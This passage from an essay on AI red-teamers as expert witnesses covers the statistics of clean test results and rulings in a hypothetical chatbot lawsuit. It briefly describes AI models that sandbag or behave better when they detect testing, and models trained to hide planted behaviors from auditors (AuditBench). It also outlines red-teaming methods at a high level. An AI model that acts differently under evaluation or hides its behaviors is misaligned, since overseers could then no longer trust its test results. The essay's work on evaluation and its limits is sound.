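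Carlson reasoned in much the same way about his tire. According to the Justice Department's brief, he concluded that the tire had a defect from a "paucity of evidence" of overdeflection. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that this depended on the "implicit proposition" that his inspection could show that nobody had abused the tire. He never said how often an overdeflected tire shows fewer than two of his four signs, and if that happens often, finding fewer than two is only weak evidence that the tire wasn't overdeflected.

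The red-teamer also assumes that if the chatbot did reveal addresses, she would probably have got one, which may well be true. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no car can be sure there isn't one, but the same glance doesn't rule out a spider. In *Frazier*, one study suggested that pubic hair usually doesn't transfer to the female partner, so finding none was weak evidence that nothing had happened. An examiner had found semen in most of his cases, and if that pattern applied to the victim's case, finding no semen would have been much stronger evidence.

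### Three hundred clean conversations

The calculation that limited the red-teamer's false-alarm rate after twenty clean chatbots also works for clean conversations. It treats each of *n* conversations as a separate trial with the same unknown chance *p* of a failure. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which they would all go well only 5 percent of the time. For 300 conversations:

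(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So 300 clean conversations put the upper limit at about 1 percent. (The earlier range for three bad replies in fifty left 2.5 percent at each end. By that stricter convention, the limit here is 1.2 percent.)

For more than about 30 trials, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has had no complications in 30 operations may still have a complication rate of almost 10 percent.

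The limit is the highest plausible failure rate, not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be zero. Drug-safety staff use the same rule to limit how common a side effect could be if a trial didn't detect it, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is. A lawyer who told the jury that the chatbot "fails 1 percent of the time" because it passed 300 tests would be mistaking the limit for an estimate.

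On the other hand, a 1 percent failure rate can mean many failures, such as 2,000 for a shop whose chatbot has 200,000 conversations. The shop's records in the bookcase example contained 12 pieces of bad advice in that many conversations. At that rate, a random sample of 300 conversations would contain no bad advice about 98 percent of the time.

The limit also applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. If 40 of the 300 were in Spanish, the limit for Spanish is about 7 percent, because it has to be calculated from those 40 alone. If all 300 were single questions, they set no limit on how often the chatbot fails after thirty friendly messages. It could pass all 300 and still give bad advice about wall straps in seven out of ten long conversations.

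*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking about any report of "zero events" how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The rule of three uses only the number of patients. If a red-teamer sends 300 messages and skims the replies, she could miss an address in one of them, and the formula would still give her an upper limit of 1 percent.

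### When a clean result should change anyone's mind

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio to calculate how far a clean result favors one side's account over the other's. A judge can't get this from an upper limit alone. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, which makes it easy to check.

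The formula compares two possibilities, that the system is unsafe and that it is acceptable. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial elicits harm from the unsafe system, and *q*₀ the chance that it elicits harm from the acceptable one. The unsafe system gets through *n* independent trials cleanly with probability (1 − *q*₁)^*n*, and the acceptable one with probability (1 − *q*₀)^*n*. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is therefore:

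[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio close to zero is strong evidence that the system is acceptable.

Kaur applies this to a test with 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection. Suppose an unsafe model responds harmfully to 0.1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05 percent. The ratio for 520 clean replies is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. Someone who initially thought the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable would lower their estimate that it is unsafe only slightly, from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

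A clean result is informative when an unsafe system would probably have failed at least once. If "unsafe" means failing on 1 percent of prompts and "acceptable" means failing on 0.5 percent, the same 520 clean replies give a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, and the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 50 to about 7 percent. For rare failures, the number of prompts needed soon becomes impractical. Reducing the odds that the model is unsafe tenfold takes 458 clean prompts at these failure rates, but 46,049 when both rates are a hundred times lower.

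A skilled search that finds nothing can be much stronger evidence of safety than a long list of clean prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that elicits harm from 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds. The prompt collection, with its rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to match the campaign.

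But a high success rate isn't enough. If a campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and also 90 percent of acceptable ones, the ratio is exactly 1, and failing to break a system is no evidence of whether it is unsafe or acceptable. With rates of 90 and 85 percent, even five clean campaigns together are slightly weaker evidence than the single campaign above. So if a red-teamer says that she breaks nine chatbots out of ten, the court also needs to know how often she breaks acceptable ones.

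Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the formula, and real ones are hard to get. Measuring *q*₁ takes what Kaur calls a positive control, a system already known to have the flaw. Measuring *q*₀ is harder because it takes systems known to be acceptable. The paper has at least one slip that a reviewer might have caught. In a table caption, Kaur claims that two rows differ a hundredfold in the evidence they provide, but the figures are 3.17 and 2.92 bits. A judge could still accept the formula, which doesn't depend on that caption or on Kaur's example rates.

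### What counts as one trial

Both calculations require independent trials, and a red-teamer's attempts usually aren't independent. She reads each reply before choosing her next message, and if her approach is wrong, she may waste a hundred messages on it. Kaur would count the whole search as one trial. A second trial would be a new search by someone who hadn't seen the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favor by counting each message as a separate trial.

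So the red-teamer can't use the rule of three to claim an upper limit of 5 percent on the failure rate from her sixty improvised conversations, as she could if the sixty had been chosen at random from the shop's records.

Prompts written in advance can also resemble each other. Suppose the 300 test messages are really 30 messages with ten variations of each. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of messages by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variations and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the 300 messages count as about 158 independent ones. The limit nearly doubles, to about 1.9 percent. If all ten variations always gave the same result, the 300 messages would count as only 30, and the limit would be almost 10 percent. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.

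One good reply doesn't show that a message is harmless, because sending exactly the same message again can produce a different reply. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that prompts with equally clean test records can have quite different failure rates. A message that produces an address 5 percent of the time will produce none in ten tries about 60 percent of the time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), every model tested failed at least occasionally when researchers repeated the same prompts. The estimated failure rates were close to zero after a few repeats and settled at a higher level only after more.

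Published figures don't always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which used 328 prompts and counted four on which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were bad. Four in 328 is a fair figure for prompts, but it isn't the rate of bad responses a customer would receive.

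### From her test score to her null result

The red-teamer from the laboratory test already has a positive control, because she searched twenty chatbots with planted flaws and found the flaws in 17. Her sensitivity of 85 percent can serve as *q*₁ if her whole four-hour search is treated as a single trial.

Here *q*₀ is zero because she reports a flaw only if she can show messages that trigger it, and no messages can do that in the "acceptable" system, a chatbot that never reveals addresses. The likelihood ratio is therefore (1 − 0.85)/(1 − 0), or 0.15. But her test was small, and her true sensitivity could be as low as 64 percent, which would make the ratio 0.36.

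What this means for the shop's chatbot depends on how likely the flaw was before she started:

| Chance of the flaw before the search | After, if sensitivity is 85% | After, if sensitivity is 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 26% |
| 20% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 2% |

A red-teamer usually has no special knowledge of the starting odds in the left-hand column. She might if she has tested many similar chatbots and kept count, but otherwise she should give the court her sensitivity and leave the starting odds to others. If she said "There is a 96 percent chance that it is safe," the figure would sound like a result of her search, although it depends just as much on somebody's guess that one chatbot in five has the flaw.

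She also has to use her sensitivity to the kind of flaw at issue. If she found seven of the ten planted flaws that needed long conversations, her ratio for such a flaw is 0.3, twice as high. The way a flaw got into the system can matter too. For *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviors and built an AI agent to look for them. The agent's success varied greatly with the training method. Models that had learned the behavior from specially written documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training to keep the behavior secret made auditing harder still. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent, so a tool's score can't replace a score for the tester who uses it.

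A second tester's search helps less when some flaws are harder to find than others. If two testers each find 85 percent of flaws and every flaw is equally hard to find, both will miss about 2 percent of flaws (0.15 × 0.15). But suppose both testers always find the easiest half of the flaws, and each finds 70 percent of the rest. Each still finds 85 percent overall, but now both miss 4.5 percent (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3). In the worst case, every tester finds the same 85 percent, and further searches add nothing.

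### Estimating what two teams missed

Red-teamers rarely find nothing. More often, they report some failures and imply that there are few others. If two teams have searched the same system separately, the overlap between their lists is a rough check on that claim.

Biologists developed a method called capture-recapture to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them and catch more on another day. If most of the second catch is already marked, they have probably seen most of the population. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that researchers introduced the method to software inspections in 1992. In these inspections, people look for faults early in a program's development, and the method estimates how many they missed.

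Suppose one team finds 20 failures in the chatbot and another finds 15, with 6 on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the failures, then its 15 are 30 percent of the total, and the total is 50:

*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂)/*m* = (20 × 15)/6 = 50

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of failures on both. The teams found 29 different failures between them (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 of the estimated 50 remain unfound. Their joint coverage, the share of possible failures they found, would be 58 percent.

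That estimate is rough even if everything goes well. By chance, the overlap could easily have been four or eight, which would make the total 75 or about 38.

The bigger problem is that the formula relies on every failure being equally easy to find. Suppose five of the six shared failures were obvious enough for anyone to notice. Without those five, the first team found 15 failures and the second found 10, with one in common. The formula then gives 150, plus the five obvious ones. One shared failure is far too few to make that figure reliable, but the example shows how much obvious failures can lower the estimate.

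Shared blind spots have the same effect. If neither team tested in Spanish, another 50 failures that occur only in Spanish would appear on neither list, and the formula would still give 50 when the true total was 100. Red-teamers who download the same prompts and read the same papers are likely to share blind spots.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare lists of patients. If being on one list makes a patient more likely to be on the other, the estimate comes out too low, explains *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, which recommends using at least three lists. With only two, their independence can't be tested, according to *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada*. If the two teams instead divide the work, with one testing refunds and the other addresses, their lists will hardly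 overlap and the estimate will be much too high.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested the method on documents with known defects. They used data from professionals at a NASA center who had inspected software requirements, including those for a cash machine (29 defects) and a parking garage (27). The estimates of the number of defects were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version they tried was accurate enough to rely on. With four or five, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others typically came within 5 to 16 percent of the true number.

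That is encouraging, but a 17-page document is much less to search than a chatbot, and its inspectors knew when they had reached the end. A judge should probably use the figure of 21 only as a minimum, and only if the teams worked separately on the same task. The figure is still useful against a witness who claims that two teams have found nearly everything.

Capture-recapture doesn't help if both teams find nothing, because the formula then divides zero by zero. A client can avoid this by planting some flaws first. If a tester finds 8 of 10 planted flaws and 12 real ones, the same reasoning suggests there are 15 real ones in total. Briand and colleagues mention an old criticism of this approach, that planted flaws tend to be easier to find than real ones. If so, this method will also underestimate the total.

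### Attacks that nobody has thought of

Coverage is the share of possible attacks that were tested, so calculating it requires the total number of possible attacks. A skeptical lawyer could object that no such total exists, because people can write to a chatbot in any language and at any length, and someone may invent a new technique next year.

Some published coverage figures count something other than the share of failures found. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), the "coverage score" is the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the software triggered a failure. A tool could score six by finding one failure in each category, even if it missed hundreds of others. The score may be useful for comparing tools, but a witness shouldn't tell a jury that a six means the tool found every failure.

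For ordinary use, a tester can do better than counting attacks by estimating the chance that the next customer will encounter a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The Good-Turing estimate, published in 1953, is a simple way to do this. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations, because many one-off failures suggest that other kinds remain unseen. If the shop examines 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and sees eight kinds of failure once each, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 0.8 percent.

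*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for when to stop testing. Stopping as soon as the results look good is tempting, but it makes an ordinary confidence limit too optimistic. The new method gives an upper limit that remains valid however often the tester checks her results, so she can stop as soon as it falls below a level she chose beforehand. A red-teamer who stops because she has found nothing new for an hour has no such guarantee.

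The estimate still depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. If "leave the strap off" and "use tape instead" are two kinds that each appeared once, they raise the estimate, but if they are the same kind, it has appeared twice and no longer counts toward it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing to machine-learning systems, treats this definition as a key step. Li and colleagues let the developer decide, for instance by calling a failure new if the existing fixes wouldn't have prevented it. In court, the other side should be able to see the definition and recalculate the estimate with a different one.

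These methods need a sample of real use, or at least a known relationship between the test and real use. Test collections often look different from real use. Kaur compared two collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real users sent to chatbots. On one measure, prompts in the collections had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the users' messages. Most of those users weren't attacking anything, so this doesn't show that the collections are unlike real attacks.

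The objection is right about deliberate attackers. They don't choose messages at random, and an attacker who knows what the testers tried will try something else, so nobody can turn a failed search into a probability that no attacker will ever succeed. A witness can at most make a claim about stated methods and a stated amount of effort, such as "a tester with my skill is unlikely to get an address through the public chat window in four hours."

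### A chatbot that behaves better during tests

Every calculation so far assumes that the system behaves the same way for the red-teamer as for everyone else. As Kaur notes, that assumption fails if a model sandbags when it detects a test. It would also fail if the shop's software blocked her account after several suspicious messages, and everything she sent after that would be wasted.

Suppose a flawed chatbot has a 20 percent chance of recognizing the red-teamer's search and behaving perfectly throughout, and that otherwise she finds the flaw 85 percent of the time. The chance that she finds nothing in a flawed chatbot is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.32, so the likelihood ratio is more than twice the 0.15 she would have claimed. If the chatbot recognizes either all such searches or none, repeating them cannot bring the ratio below 0.2.

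Her laboratory score doesn't solve this problem, because the planted flaws may not have included one that disappears when the chatbot detects a test. Evidence from outside testing, such as the shop's records of real conversations, might help. A red-teamer could also use an ordinary customer account and mix her attacks with questions about sofas. Neither would prove that the chatbot hadn't detected her testing. The risk may be remote for a furniture chatbot, and a judge shouldn't exclude a witness merely because the other side can imagine it. It is more serious when a witness's opinion is that a powerful new model lacks some dangerous ability.

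### What she can say

"The chatbot is safe" claims far more than the red-teamer's four hours can support. "I found no evidence that it reveals addresses" is true, but jurors may hear it as the same thing. She needs to describe the search in the same breath:

"I spent four hours trying to make the September version reveal a customer's address through the public chat window, and I didn't succeed. In a test under similar conditions I found 17 of 20 planted flaws, including seven of the ten that needed long conversations. I worked only in English."

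If the red-teamer has tested a random sample of real questions, she can also testify about the rate: "I sent the chatbot 300 questions chosen at random from those customers asked in August. None of the replies contained an address. If more than about 1 percent of such questions produced an address, there would have been less than a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 300 replies." She shouldn't shorten this to "I am 95 percent sure that the rate is below 1 percent", because the calculation doesn't account for how likely the flaw was before the test.

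Many developers don't publish enough for anyone to write such sentences. Kaur looked at nine public reports on leading AI models and found only one harm rate given with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None gave enough information to judge how independent the trials were.

A null result can also matter in a lawsuit even if it doesn't prove that a product was safe. If the customer in the bookcase case says the shop was careless, the shop may want to show that it hired a tester before release and that she found nothing. Her search may have been too short to rule out the strap flaw but still as thorough as anyone could reasonably expect of a furniture shop. The shop's lawyer should then offer the search as evidence of care, and the tester should describe what she did without claiming that the chatbot had no flaws.

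Some red-teamers will have neither a test score nor a random sample. Such a witness can still say what she tried and that it didn't work, which might be enough to contradict someone who claims a particular attack always succeeds. But if a lawyer asks whether her search would have found the flaw, she has to say she doesn't know.

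## Ruling on the testimony

Suppose the bookcase lawsuit is close to trial and the shop asks the judge to exclude the red-teamer's testimony. The red-teamer has five years' experience, but this time she has never taken the laboratory's test. She has complete logs for one finding, the thirty-message conversation that she repeated ten times. The chatbot said to leave the strap off in seven of those repeats. She says it also gave her dangerous advice about a bunk bed, a heater and a glass shelf. For those she has only notes, which include the chatbot's final replies but few of the messages that led to them.

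She offers three opinions:

1. The chatbot gave dangerous advice about wall straps under the conditions in her logs.
2. Ordinary customers would probably get the same advice.
3. A competent developer would have found the problem before release.

At a hearing, the customer's lawyer must show the judge that each opinion more likely than not meets every requirement of Rule 702. Under Rule 104(a), only the evidence rules on privilege apply at this stage, so the judge can consider material that the jury may never see, such as letters from the red-teamer's former clients.

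### The advice in the logs

For the first opinion, the lawyer shows the judge the ten transcripts. The shop's own expert sent the same messages to the same version and got the bad advice in five of ten tries, so there is little to dispute about reliability.

The shop's better argument is that the transcripts will mislead the jury. Nobody has the customer's own conversation, and jurors who read the bad advice seven times may assume that he received it too. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if a risk like this substantially outweighs its value. Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, cites the example of *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which the defense wanted to show jurors how easily someone could fake a text message. The appeals court upheld the demonstration's exclusion because nobody had tried to connect it to Peterson's case.

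There is a connection here because the shop claims that its chatbot always recommends the strap. The judge admits the first opinion with two limits. The red-teamer may say that the advice broke the shop's safety rule, but she may not call it "dangerous", because whether a bookcase would fall from a stone wall is a question for an engineer. She also may not present the other three replies as findings, because without the earlier messages nobody can tell whether she had asked the chatbot for an example of bad advice.

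Another judge might let her describe those three replies as things she saw and leave the missing messages to cross-examination. If the shop had admitted that its chatbot sometimes gives bad advice about straps, a judge could reasonably exclude even the logged finding, since it would add little and might mislead the jury.

### What ordinary customers would get

The lawyer's best argument for the second opinion starts with the messages, which contain no technical tricks. Plenty of customers also have stone walls and strict landlords. The red-teamer adds that she warned earlier clients about similar failures, and two wrote back that customers had run into the problem. Red-teamers rarely get such feedback, so the letters have some value as evidence.

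The shop's lawyer asks her what "probably" means. Suppose the chatbot gives the bad advice in 12 of every 200,000 conversations. A customer then has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of getting it in one conversation, but someone will almost certainly get it over 200,000 conversations. Her opinion would be right about the whole group but badly wrong about the single customer. The word "expected" was ambiguous in the same way in *Frazier*.

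The lawyer then asks how many similar warnings she has given. She doesn't know, because her notes on those jobs are incomplete. Two correct warnings would be impressive out of three, but not out of thirty.

The judge excludes the second opinion. The red-teamer may still testify that sending the thirty messages takes no special skill. Jurors can judge for themselves whether a customer might write similar messages, but neither they nor the red-teamer can infer from the thirty messages how often customers do.

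If the two letters concerned very similar chatbots, a more lenient judge might accept the narrower opinion that some customers would get this advice. A judge could also postpone the decision and order the shop to produce a random sample of its customers' conversations. That is probably the best course if the records exist, because they are direct evidence of how often customers get the advice.

### What a competent developer would have found

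The third opinion is closer to her daily work. The lawyer produces nine of her old reports, with the clients' names removed. She tested long conversations in all nine. The shop's records show that its tester asked only single questions. The lawyer compares her to PCAST's surgeon, who could judge a colleague's work from experience.

The shop replies that nine reports by one person show how that person works. Most of the practitioners in the interview study described earlier worked only with single messages. The red-teamer also knew about the accident before she started testing.

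Her opinion contains two claims, one about what a competent developer would have tested and one about what those tests would have revealed. Even if the first is right, the second may be wrong. Suppose the shop has 300 product rules and a developer tests 100 of them, chosen at random, with one long conversation each. The developer has a one in three chance of testing the strap rule. If the developer's messages are as effective as the red-teamer's, the chatbot gives the bad advice in about 70 percent of those conversations. The chance of finding the flaw is then about 23 percent (1/3 × 0.7), and less effective messages would lower it. A developer who concentrated on safety rules would be more likely to find the flaw, but the red-teamer has no data on how many developers do that.

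The judge lets her describe the testing she did for the nine clients and point out that the shop's records show nothing similar. She may not say that a competent developer would have found the flaw.

Reasonable judges could be stricter or more lenient than this ruling. One might exclude the comparison with her nine jobs, because jurors could mistake one tester's habits for a professional standard. Another might treat her like the surgeon and admit her opinion that the testing was inadequate, particularly if the shop had done almost none. An appeals court might well uphold either ruling, provided the judge had actually decided whether the testimony was reliable.

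### Admitting part of an opinion

These rulings let the jury see what the red-teamer demonstrated without hearing the conclusions she couldn't support. They will achieve little if the customer's lawyer tells jurors in closing argument that "any customer would have got this advice", so the judge should also restrict what the lawyer can argue. Furman cites a New York case, *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which the court overturned a judgment for the defendant because its lawyer had claimed, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

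A judge can also limit how much certainty a witness claims. Under the committee's note to the 2023 amendment, forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty, or a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", if their method is subjective and could therefore be wrong. Some judges had already imposed such limits. In *United States v. Glynn* (2008), a federal judge in New York allowed a firearms examiner to say only that a match was "more likely than not".

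For the red-teamer, the equivalent would be "in seven of ten repeats" instead of "reliably" or "with professional certainty". But an unsupported opinion is still unsupported when it is worded cautiously. "A competent developer would more likely than not have found it" still means a probability above 50 percent, and she has no evidence for that figure. "Might have found it" is easier to defend but hardly helps the jury.

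Warnings have limits too. Cen and colleagues discuss *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a secret program's estimate of a defendant's risk at sentencing. The court required a written warning about each score's problems, including that it relied on group data and that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population. But the warning gave the defendant no way to find out whether these problems had affected his own score.

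If the two sides' experts disagree, the judge can appoint a neutral one under Rule 706. The expert must agree to serve and must tell both sides what he finds. Either side may question him before trial and cross-examine him at trial. In most civil cases the parties pay him, in shares the judge sets. Either side may still call its own experts.

A neutral expert asked for an overall opinion on the chatbot would rely on personal habits too, because the field has no agreed method, and jurors might trust him too much because the judge chose him. A measurement would be more useful. For example, he could run the trial suggested earlier, with several testers who hadn't heard about the accident. That would help with the third opinion, although it might cost more than a lawsuit over a bookcase is worth.

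### Should the jury decide instead?

The customer's lawyer could argue that all these defects affect only the weight of the testimony. The shop's lawyer can get the red-teamer to admit that she studied no real customers' conversations, and jurors can understand that without a judge's help. Excluding her testimony would also keep them from hearing the good parts of her reasoning.

This argument has a respectable basis. Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* that US evidence rules are fairly lenient because of a preference for trusting juries to discount weak evidence. But they also warn that trials can fill up with forensic evidence nobody has examined properly.

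The shop can cite the 2023 amendment in reply, which requires the judge to find the red-teamer's basis sufficient before the jury weighs her opinion. Ten repeats are enough to support "it gave this advice in seven of ten tries", so an objection that she should have run thirty goes to weight. But they don't support an opinion about all customers, and cross-examination can't supply the missing evidence.

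Cross-examination also works poorly when records are missing. The shop's lawyer can ask how many of her warnings were wrong, but if she never wrote them down, the jury learns only that she doesn't know. Jurors may remember the two client letters and forget that the rest of her record is missing.

### Testing the same chatbot

Cross-examination works better if the other side can run its own tests. The shop can easily check the red-teamer's work because it controls the chatbot, but the customer may have more trouble checking the shop's. Suppose the shop replaces the September version, blocks the red-teamer's account and then calls its own tester to testify that he found nothing wrong. The red-teamer would have no way to check the tester's result.

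Cen and colleagues describe a Catch-22 in such disputes. To get access to a system, a party has to show why it needs access, but it often can't do that without already having it. Companies can also refuse access by citing trade secrets, users' privacy or cost. Even a party that gets access may lack the experts, computing power and software to use it. Cen and colleagues list red-teaming among the tasks that can need a lot of computing power.

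Their clearest figures come from TrueAllele, a program that analyzes mixed DNA samples. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to its source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court thought published descriptions of the method and existing studies were enough. A New Jersey court ordered disclosure in *State v. Pickett* (2021), pointing out that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support. By the reasoning in *Pickett*, a judge shouldn't treat the shop's own test results as a substitute for letting the customer's expert test the chatbot.

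Source code alone wouldn't be enough for the red-teamer anyway. Abebe and colleagues point out that reading code can reveal programming mistakes, but someone has to run a statistical program to learn how often it gets things wrong. They propose letting the defense in a criminal case choose the inputs that matter most to the defendant and the measure of performance. In the bookcase case, the customer's side might choose long conversations with tenants who have stone walls, and count how often the chatbot tells them to skip the strap.

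Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, which gives a judge room to compromise. They also propose a test for disputes over access that draws on existing legal ideas such as relevance and proportionality, and uses the legal claim as a baseline for how much access a party needs. The red-teamer can find out what customers would read without seeing the model's internal parameters. A judge could order the shop to keep the September version running and give each side's expert 500 conversations through identical test accounts, with full logs.

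An order for the chatbot should specify who keeps the test accounts working and who backs up the results. When *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI, the company gave them two virtual machines for searching its training data. Partway through, the publishers' programs and search results disappeared from one of the machines, and each side blamed the other. The *Times* said it had already spent more than 150 hours on the search.

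If the shop no longer has the September version, that doesn't make the red-teamer's second opinion reliable. Rule 702 has no exception for cases where better evidence is unavailable. But a judge could reasonably stop the shop from relying on its tester's clean result if the shop had prevented anyone else from checking it.

### When software chose the attacks

Now suppose the thirty messages came from an attack program built on a language model. The red-teamer told it to look for bad safety advice and left it running overnight. It tried 4,000 conversations and found the strap flaw in one. She doesn't know why the program chose those messages. It could generate an explanation if she asked, but the explanation might not describe what produced the choice.

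This makes little difference to the first opinion, because anyone can still resend the messages. The program's choices matter much more if she testifies about how hard the flaw was to find, or says that a night without failures means the chatbot is safe. Her five years of experience didn't guide the search, so she can't rely on them to explain it. She would need test results for the program, such as how many planted flaws it finds in similar chatbots with the same settings and running time.

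Rule 702 would still apply, because she is an expert who relies on the program's output. She should also expect questions about her instructions to it. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* ordered the plaintiff to disclose the AI prompts its expert used, reasoning that an expert's methodology is open to examination. That order was on hold in early December 2026 while the district judge reviewed it. In a Texas case, an engineer hired by 3M handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". If the red-teamer had told her program to make the shop's chatbot look dangerous, the jury would probably hear about it.

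### Proposed Rule 707

A lawyer might try to do without an expert. Suppose the attack program prints a report that rates the chatbot "high risk", and the lawyer calls the technician who started the program as a witness. According to Furman's report, Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to an AI system's output if no expert testifies about it. The advisory committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap.

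The May 2026 draft would apply Rule 702's four requirements to an AI system's output if the same statement from a human witness would have to meet them. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, and the draft note gives the example of convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The other side would also have to receive reasonable notice.

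Under this draft, the "high risk" rating would need much more support than the technician could give. The rule presumably wouldn't apply to the transcripts, because the customer offers "leave the strap off" to prove what the chatbot wrote, not as sound advice about furniture.

The draft note compares AI systems that nobody can explain with witnesses who rely on experience. In both cases, someone has to show how the method leads to a reliable conclusion. If nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the proponent hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the system was trained and presenting studies that show it is rarely wrong. Under the note, judges should also consider whether those studies resemble the case, what records the system keeps, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators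 can access the system.

The rule is not in force and seems unlikely to be adopted. The committee published an earlier version for comment in August 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Some commenters saw no need for a rule yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Many thought the original term, "machine-generated", was too broad. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a trial lawyers' group worried the rule would make routine evidence, such as location data, harder to use. Others feared that the cost of experts would favor wealthy parties.

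At its meeting on May 7, 2026, the committee preferred the revised draft but decided not to publish it for comment, a required step before it could go ahead. Instead, it planned to consult technology experts in the fall. At the October 15 meeting in Boston, panelists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By November 3, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

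Without the new rule, a judge could still decide that Rule 702 covers the technician's printout. But the lawyer could argue that the printout need only satisfy Rule 901, which covers authenticity. A lawyer can satisfy that rule by showing that a process "produces an accurate result", and the draft note to Rule 707 describes the threshold for authenticity as significantly lower than the one for reliability.
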